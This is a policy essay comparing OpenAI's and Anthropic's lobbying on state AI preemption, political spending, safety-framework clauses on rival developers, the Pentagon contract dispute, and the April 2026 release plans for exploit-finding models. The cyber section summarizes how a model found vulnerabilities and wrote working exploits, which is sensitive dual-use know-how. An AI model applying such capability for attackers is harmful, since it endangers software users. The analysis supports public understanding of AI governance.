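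### The March 2025 submissions

Early in 2025 the White House asked the public for ideas for an AI action plan, and OpenAI and Anthropic replied a week apart. OpenAI put preemption first. In its submission, Lehane (2025) complained that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year. He proposed that companies voluntarily work with federal experts, who would test models and learn about their risks, and in return get "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on the security of frontier models. His example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed almost six months earlier. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress. In an interview that Insurance Journal (2025) published, he said more bluntly that part of the incentive "ought to be that you don't have to go through the state stuff".

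Lehane also argued that state laws would give China an advantage because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. That may be true, but his bargain was lopsided because a company that joined would have exchanged binding state rules for a partnership he described as purely voluntary.

Anthropic (2025) first asked the government to keep the federal AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, and give it the staff and classified computers to examine powerful models. Anthropic thought the law should require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them. It also asked for tighter export controls on chips, better security at AI laboratories and 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027. Like OpenAI, Anthropic was not demanding immediate regulation, but it saw federal testing as a step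 toward a legal duty, while OpenAI saw it as something companies could offer in exchange for relief from one. After the administration published its plan, Anthropic welcomed much of it in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* but still wanted transparency standards for AI development.

### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The moratorium went further than OpenAI had proposed, since it covered far more than frontier safety and created no federal rules to replace the state laws. Altman told a Senate committee the same month that he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of regulations.

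Amodei criticized the moratorium in The New York Times on 5 June. He argued that ten years was far too long for a technology that could change the world within two, and that the moratorium would stop states from acting while the country had no national policy. He wanted Congress to make developers disclose how they test their models and reduce risks. He accepted that such a standard could then supersede state laws.

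On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general had also opposed it, so Anthropic deserves little of the credit. In December, President Trump instead signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Illinois enacted its own AI law the following July.

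### A floor or a ceiling

OpenAI asked for much more federal regulation in 2026 than it had a year earlier. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint published on 2 June, called on Congress to require yearly audits, incident reports and, once CAISI was ready, a federal evaluation of the most capable models before their public release. CAISI would be able to recommend changes but not block a release. OpenAI also dropped its earlier request for liability protection, writing that the law "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility". It still wanted Congress to preempt state laws on the same frontier risks once the federal framework was in place, leaving states to regulate areas such as child safety, energy and AI education.

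The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, warned that the country could lose its state laws before the federal replacement worked. Congress can override state laws quickly, but building a federal testing system takes years, and nobody has agreed on how to measure some of the risks it would test for. The institute also pointed out that OpenAI had not defined "severe risk", although the proposed rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depended on the term. OpenAI partly met the objection about timing by putting the federal framework before preemption, but it did not say whether "in place" meant that Congress had passed the law or that CAISI was able to carry it out.

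Two days after the blueprint, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft AI bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that it would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July Lehane called the work in Congress "a productive step forward".

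Amodei was meanwhile becoming less willing to let Congress override the states. He argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws were no longer enough and that the government needed the power to block dangerous models. In the second of his essays on pacing AI development, he wrote that a federal law should mainly be a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas, citing the urgency of the situation. He also wanted existing liability law left intact, so that a company that failed to take reasonable care would pay for the harm it caused even if it had complied with every AI regulation. But he did not think liability could ensure safety without regulation.

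In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Amodei on both points. He would accept preemption on everyday matters such as deepfakes, content labeling and child safety, but not on frontier models. OpenAI would do nearly the reverse, giving frontier safety to Congress and leaving child safety to the states.

OpenAI still wanted a single federal framework in the autumn. Its *Public policy agenda*, one of the sources Pielemeier and colleagues used in November to determine the company's position, supports matching state laws as a path toward "an eventual federal framework".

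OpenAI's blueprint calls for certified outside organizations to assess frontier developers periodically, which is similar to the evaluations the Massachusetts Senate wants. Yet if Congress adopted the blueprint in full, federal law would override a Massachusetts law on the same risks. Under the federal floor Amodei proposes, the state could keep any stricter requirement. Stan's (2026) headline, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, fairly describes the argument over Massachusetts. It fits the wider dispute less well, because the companies also disagree about whether a regulator should be able to stop a release.

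OpenAI's best argument for a single standard is still Lehane's 2025 argument to Newsom about federal expertise. In July 2026, Lehane added that inconsistent laws would divert resources from safety work, especially at start-ups. This second argument is less persuasive for frontier laws like California's, which imposes its main duties only on large developers.

The argument for letting states regulate AI is that they have acted and Congress has not. OpenAI's own history supports this argument, because the company wants to base the federal framework on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, all of which would have been largely unenforceable if the moratorium had passed. A federal ceiling could block useful new state laws in the same way unless Congress, which has not yet passed a first version, updated it often.

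### OpenAI's subpoenas to advocacy groups

In 2025 OpenAI also got into a dispute with some of the groups lobbying for state laws. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who runs a rival AI company, was suing to stop OpenAI's restructuring. In that case, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode and The Midas Project, a small watchdog. Nathan Calvin of Encode made his subpoena public in October. He wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinnertime in August with a demand for private messages, including his communications about SB 53, a bill Encode was then trying to get through the California legislature. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics and denied that Musk was behind Encode's work.

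Jason Kwon, replying for OpenAI, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case and that OpenAI had good reason to ask who funded the group and whether it was working with Musk. He called the subpoena an ordinary part of litigation. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, disagreed publicly, writing that the subpoena did not "seem great" and that saying so might risk his career.

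Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about money. Once Encode had taken a side, OpenAI could reasonably ask whether its opponent was funding Encode. It is much harder to see why a lawsuit about OpenAI's corporate structure required Calvin's messages about a transparency bill. Even if OpenAI did not intend to intimidate anyone, a small nonprofit that receives such a demand has to pay lawyers and worry about exposing its contacts.

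### Who paid for the election campaigns

In August 2025 a group of technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate that spending with candidates. Leading the Future supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It began with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a venture capital firm, gave $25 million each. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists another $25 million from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna.

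The Brockmans gave their own money, not OpenAI's. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because the first had caused a revolt inside the company. Curi also names the OpenAI researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe among the individual donors on the safety side.

Anthropic gave $40 million of company money to Public First Action, a nonprofit in a rival network that supports stronger regulation. The network also has two super PACs, one for Democrats and one for Republicans. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic had forbidden the nonprofit to spend the company's donations on elections, and that Amodei had personally given the network $1 million. Gage also lists Anthropic researchers among the super PACs' donors. The spending restriction matters legally but probably matters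 less in practice, because the network can pay for its advocacy with Anthropic's money and ask other donors to focus on campaigns.

Brockman's donations were in tension with OpenAI's lobbying. The company welcomed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and later recommended it as a model for Congress. Six months after Governor Hochul signed it, the network Brockman had helped fund was spending millions of dollars against Alex Bores, one of the act's two sponsors, in a Democratic primary for Congress. OpenAI did not pay for that campaign, but a legislator deciding whether to sponsor the next such bill would have noticed both the company's praise for the law and the spending against Bores.

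### The 2026 primaries and midterms

Both networks spent more on the fight over Bores, in New York's 12th District, than on any other race of the year. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge put the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all the primaries. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future made an example of Bores without gaining an ally in the seat. Bores told The Intercept afterward that the spending had made AI a more prominent issue.

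The industry network became cautious after June and spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Shortly before the November vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarized his analysis, Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

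The results below come from Stan and Gage.

| Race | What the networks did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores; Public First backed him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future backed Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future backed Aaron Flint, a Republican | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future backed Laurie Buckhout, a Republican | Buckhout lost |
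| Florida 25th | Leading the Future backed Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat; Public First backed Scott Singer, a Republican | Moskowitz won |
| California 11th | Public First backed Scott Wiener, a Democrat | Wiener won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First backed Pete Ricketts, a Republican | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future's biggest bet on a competitive general election race was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". The Democrats Public First backed won, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. The winners included Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who will be able to vote on whether Congress should override California's law.

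Totals for the whole election vary with the counting method. Gage gives $72.3 million for AI-focused super PACs, of which the industry side spent $27.9 million and the groups favoring regulation $44.4 million. Stan cites a tracker that puts the total at $79 million. White (2026), who runs that tracker, found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that in races where money could have made a difference, most of the spending by crypto and AI groups had backed losing candidates.

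The results do not clearly show that voters supported Anthropic's policies. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and gained more than 40 seats in the House. A network that backed Democrats was therefore likely to look effective, and Public First's record divides clearly by party. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) pointed out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more voters cited corruption or the cost of living. Many voters were also angry about data centers rather than frontier safety. They voted against them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and Anthropic needs data centers as much as OpenAI does.

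The results are better evidence about the threat that Leading the Future was supposed to pose. Rick Claypool of the campaign finance watchdog Public Citizen compared it to the crypto industry's super PAC, which had built a huge fund to punish unfriendly candidates and reward friendly ones. That strategy depends on politicians being afraid, but Leading the Future's early threats also brought in money for the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began donating because he did not want a rich and ruthless group to silence candidates on AI. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million after the election and said it would be back in 2028.

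## Safety commitments when a rival does not match them

The companies' own safety frameworks largely determine when they must delay releasing a dangerous model. A company that delays may lose customers and perhaps its lead, and the world may be no safer if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model a few weeks later. In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote its framework with this problem in mind, and Anthropic did the same in February 2026. Days later, Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI over limits on military use, which neither framework covered.

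### Anthropic's promise to pause

The original Responsible Scaling Policy centered on a promise to pause development and deployment. GovAI, an AI policy research institute, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the pause would apply if Anthropic could not put the safeguards for the next AI Safety Level in place before its models reached that level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

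The 2023 text of the promise allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building dangerous AI recklessly. In October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote under which it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the risk. If it did, it would also have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

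Anthropic went much further in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. It hopes to promote the recommendations by example and through lobbying, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

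Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ most from its own plans on models that could automate AI research. It recommends that any company with such a model make a strong argument that nobody could use it to cause a catastrophe, including thieves backed by a major state and the company's own chief executive. The company should also show that the model itself is unlikely to cause one. Anthropic's own plan for that stage includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work and systematic tests of Claude's behavior. It expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but offers no guarantee that a model this advanced would be safe.

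Anthropic replaced the old promise with new reporting duties. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals. It will publicly grade its progress toward these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

An appendix sets out when competitors' behavior would still oblige Anthropic to delay. The appendix's firm commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 of the policy defined as able to compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong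 evidence that every competitor at or near that level has contained the risk, it must delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

Some readers took version 3.0 to mean that Anthropic would pause only in these situations. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, Anthropic states that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. Version 3.4 also narrows the definition of a highly capable model. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were doing a great deal of the research but overall progress was steady because other sources of progress were declining.

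### OpenAI's clause on other developers

According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's 2023 framework ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced it in April 2025, dropped the lower levels and kept two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement.

A model with High capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic scientific training create a known biological weapon. OpenAI must not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of danger. For example, it might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected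 computer systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards for such a model even during development, and must "halt further development" until it has specified them.

In a short section titled "Marginal risk", OpenAI recognizes that another developer might develop or release a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

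Fortune reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one. The clause leaves that possibility open, but OpenAI could not simply match the rival's standards. A less conspicuous provision may matter more in practice. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. A competitor's release could therefore influence the group's judgment without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing anything.

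OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, arguing that its usage rules and society could deal with the problem better. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because OpenAI was still responsible for its part even if a broader social response was needed.

OpenAI has since written a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's SB 53 and the European Union's code. In it, OpenAI states that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards, and the rule has no exception for competitors. Because SB 53 binds OpenAI to this document, the rule probably has more legal force than the Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI still decides what level of risk is acceptable. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in separate documents.

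### The 2026 rewrite

In August 2026 OpenAI began another revision of its safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that the company's unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the framework dated from 2023. OpenAI wanted the new rules to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training as well as deployment. Its announcement did not mention the clause on rivals.

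In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it did not announce the rewrite until eleven days after concluding that Astra might have reached that level. It confirmed the finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". It proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. This rule would apply earlier than most of the 2025 framework, which mainly restricts deployment for models below the Critical level.

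### The same model under both frameworks

Suppose a company has trained a model that can do most AI research by itself, but the safeguards for it are not ready. The two companies' frameworks set different thresholds for this danger. Anthropic's is roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's Critical threshold is a superhuman AI researcher, or a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. A model could therefore trigger Anthropic's commitments well before OpenAI's. The table assumes that the model has passed both thresholds and that OpenAI has not yet specified its safeguards for Critical models.

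| The rival's position | Anthropic, 2023 policy | Anthropic, since February 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months behind, safeguards weak or unknown | Pause | No required delay | Halt development |
| Two months behind, strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until its safeguards match | Halt development |
| Already ahead, strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until its safeguards match | Halt development |
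| Already ahead, weak safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | No required delay | May lower its requirements, but must stay more protective than the rival |

A rival two months behind is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment that applies when it is in the lead. The policy does not define "soon" or "a significant lead", but it is hard to argue that two months is not soon. Anthropic would then have to delay only if it had strong evidence that all of its competitors at or near that level had contained the risk. Otherwise it could proceed but would have to explain its reasoning in a Risk Report. If the argument that others pose similar risks played a major role in the decision, both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the report.

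OpenAI could not invoke its clause in response to the same rival, because the rival might have a dangerous model in two months but has not yet developed or released one. OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model and put them in place. Once the rival had such a model and OpenAI had confirmed that the rival's protections were weaker, OpenAI could relax its own requirements. The text is unclear on whether this would also lift the halt on development.

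For a model that automates research, OpenAI's framework is stricter on paper than Anthropic's current one. Much of the difference comes from what each company must do when it knows too little about its competitors, as will often happen. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has weaker ones, whereas Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals. Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a commitment applies.

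Anthropic's commitment is firmer, however, on biological weapons. It promises to maintain or improve its current protections against models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, whatever other companies do. OpenAI also requires safeguards before it deploys such a model, but its clause on rivals would let it lower those safeguards if another developer had released a similar model with weaker protection.

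Neither company's safety commitments are permanent. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Anthropic's board can change the company's safety policy after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### Why the companies changed, and what critics replied

Anthropic justified version 3.0 as a response to a collective action problem, in which one company's restraint helps only if the others also hold back. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also found that detailed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid, because it could not predict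 what tests or protections those models would need.

OpenAI gave a narrower explanation, writing that if another company released a dangerous model without protections, the baseline risk to the world could rise significantly and OpenAI's own safeguards would do less to reduce it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the policy as a response to changes at the frontier and emphasized the conditions OpenAI would have to meet.

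Critics of Anthropic's change replied that the old policy read as an unconditional promise, and that if the company had always intended to pause only when others did, it could have written that in 2023. The October 2024 footnote weakens this criticism somewhat, but a possible exception in a footnote is very different from a policy whose main commitments depend on competitors.

The timing also counts against Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause just as it was becoming harder to show that the promise did not apply. A fair defense is that a pause triggered by a subjective judgment would have been a poor safeguard anyway,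 and that withdrawing a promise is more honest than breaking it while it is still published. But Anthropic had spent two years presenting the policy as an example for others to follow, which weakens that defense.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, found the new framework's structure more sensible than the old one's and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But OpenAI generally had not specified how certain it must be that its safeguards work, so the critique concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This also matters if a rival does not match OpenAI's commitments, because a company that decides for itself when a risk is "sufficiently" small has some discretion even without a clause on rivals.

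Anthropic's reasoning is sound for a single company whose competitors will not stop, but it becomes dangerous when every company uses it. Each can cite the others as its reason to continue, even if all of them would prefer to wait. The same trap appears in formal models of racing. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its rival helps somewhat, although a company can be safer than a reckless rival and still be unsafe. Anthropic's duty to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if they add little to the risks others have already created, at least makes it harder to use competitors as an excuse.

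Anthropic concluded that outside bodies should decide which developers need to justify their models' safety and whether their arguments are good enough. If a company will not promise to stop alone, its best remaining option is to support a law that would stop everyone, so its position on regulation matters more than it did in 2023.

### The Pentagon dispute

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's contract barred some uses of Claude, which was already running on classified military networks. Early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that AI suppliers allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic agreed to most military work but refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

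Amodei argued that AI could assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up. He also thought current models were too unreliable to control autonomous weapons, though he did not rule out such weapons permanently. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use and that a private supplier should not be able to veto lawful military decisions. Elected governments normally decide how to fight wars, and a commander needs to know that a tool will not be withdrawn during an operation. But a supplier can normally decline to sell something for a purpose it considers dangerous, and the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else.

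Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day version 3.0 took effect, and gave Anthropic until the evening of 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would either invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company's cooperation or declare it a supply-chain risk, a designation intended for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Amodei said these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger.

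Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The same day, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The formal notice in early March was narrower. According to Amodei, it covered only the use of Claude in work on military contracts.

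Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits during the dispute. Hours after the deadline, he announced that OpenAI had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said its contract ruled out using the models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety systems, and involve staff with security clearances. OpenAI said that Anthropic should not have been designated a supply-chain risk, and it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

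Critics noticed that the contract allowed use for all lawful purposes and tied its limits on surveillance and weapons to existing laws and military policies. Anthropic had wanted to forbid both uses even where the law permitted them. OpenAI replied that its contract referred to the rules as they stood at signing, so the government could not loosen the limits by changing the rules later. On 2 March, after strong criticism from the public and its own staff, OpenAI announced additional language barring the intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Altman admitted that the company had rushed the announcement and that the deal had looked opportunistic.

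The episode supports part of Anthropic's argument for version 3.0, because a competitor took the business within hours of Anthropic's refusal. But the refusal also made the two limits a public issue, and OpenAI probably would not have strengthened its contract so quickly without the attention. Anthropic kept its position knowing that a rival might not do the same, a commitment it had just declined to make for dangerous models. An important difference is that Anthropic lost revenue and the government's goodwill by refusing a customer but could continue developing Claude, whereas a long pause in development could cause it to fall behind the frontier.

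Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two procurement laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and the designation before her. She found that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington, hearing the challenge under the other law, declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer harm but gave more weight to the military's control over its suppliers during a war. After the two rulings, Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts, but civilian agencies could use Claude again.

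## Models that find software flaws: two release plans in April 2026

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and at writing exploits, which are working attacks that use such flaws. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organizations so that they could repair their code before attackers had a similar tool. A week later, OpenAI announced that it would loosen its models' restrictions on security work for people who could show that they were defenders. It expected to reach thousands of them.

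Both companies faced the same difficulty. People who want to fix a flaw and people who want to exploit it ask a model for much the same help, so a model that refuses attackers will often refuse defenders too.

### What Anthropic's tests showed

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to search for flaws. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. It then either reported that it had found nothing or wrote up the flaw with a demonstration. The researchers gave each copy a different file, so that hundreds of copies would not all find the same bug, and had another copy screen out trivial reports.

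According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on the thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings. Another flaw had survived for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. Carlini and colleagues did not rate this flaw as critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

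Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos Preview's ability to turn a flaw into a complete chain of attack steps, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6, its next-best model, to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had since patched. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. In a second test, on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, researchers graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale of one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once, while Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

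Two other details in the report matter to the debate over access. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning, so the tool could help people who were not already skilled attackers. Anthropic also had not trained the model specifically for this work. The ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which every frontier developer is pursuing, so Anthropic could expect its rivals to develop it too.

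Outsiders could check little of this at first, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint that would let it prove later that it had held the details in April. It also hired security contractors to review reports by hand. Their severity ratings exactly matched the model's in 89% of the 198 reports they had reviewed.

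### Project Glasswing

Anthropic named 11 launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted to start with code that others depend on. Partners could scan their own software and open-source software, and test their systems by attacking them.

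Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits to cover the early work and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos Preview itself, but it wanted its customers eventually to use models of the same class "at scale". It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test those safeguards on a less capable Opus model. It thought that an independent body with members from industry and government might be the best home for such projects in the longer run.

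### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published on 14 April, announced the program's expansion to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams that protect critical software. According to Willison (2026), who found the announcement difficult to follow, individuals verify their identity with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processes.

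The program has several tiers. Anyone who passes the first check gets OpenAI's existing models with fewer interruptions from safeguards during security education, defensive programming and vulnerability research. Customers who also authenticate themselves as cyber defenders can request higher tiers. The top tier provides GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the public model GPT-5.4 that OpenAI trained to refuse less security work. It can also examine compiled programs for flaws or malicious behavior without the source code, which is useful because the source code of commercial software and malware is rarely public.

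SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's models improved their score on a set of hacking challenges from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. OpenAI had classified GPT-5.4 as having High cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, but it judged that its current safeguards reduced the risk enough for broad release. It expected versions of those safeguards to be enough for the more powerful models it was about to launch. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the strategy as a shift from restricting what models can do toward verifying who uses the most sensitive abilities.

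### How the two plans compare

| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Anthropic selects organizations | OpenAI sets criteria, automates identity checks for individuals, and vets users of the most permissive model |
| Intended reach in April 2026 | About 50 organizations | Thousands of people and hundreds of teams, but fewer for GPT-5.4-Cyber |
| What users get | A new and more capable model | Existing models with fewer refusals, or GPT-5.4-Cyber in the highest tiers |
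| How an attacker might get in | By breaking into a partner or working for one | By using a false identity, or by passing the checks and then misusing the model |
| What the company can revoke | Access to the model | Access to the model |

The plans were more similar than they look from the headline numbers. OpenAI's "thousands" referred to everyone in its program, and most of them would get existing models with fewer refusals. It first released GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted security companies, organizations and researchers, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. The models were also different, and OpenAI was adjusting one that the public could already use, so restricting it to 50 organizations would have made little sense. The April announcements therefore don't show how either company would have released the other's model.

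The two plans show a disagreement about who should decide who gets access. OpenAI wanted objective criteria that a largely automated system could apply to anyone, and wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Anthropic decided centrally, which gave it a small number of users to watch and a good idea of what each was protecting. Organizations outside its list had few options in April beyond the public models, though maintainers of open-source software could apply for access separately.

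An identity check doesn't show what someone intends to do. A criminal with a clean record could pass it, and so could one with a stolen passport and a convincing story. The check still deters some misuse, because a verified user who attacks someone is easier to trace and remove. Anthropic's list was harder to get onto, but its partners included companies with huge workforces. A thief who stole one employee's login would have reached the more powerful model.

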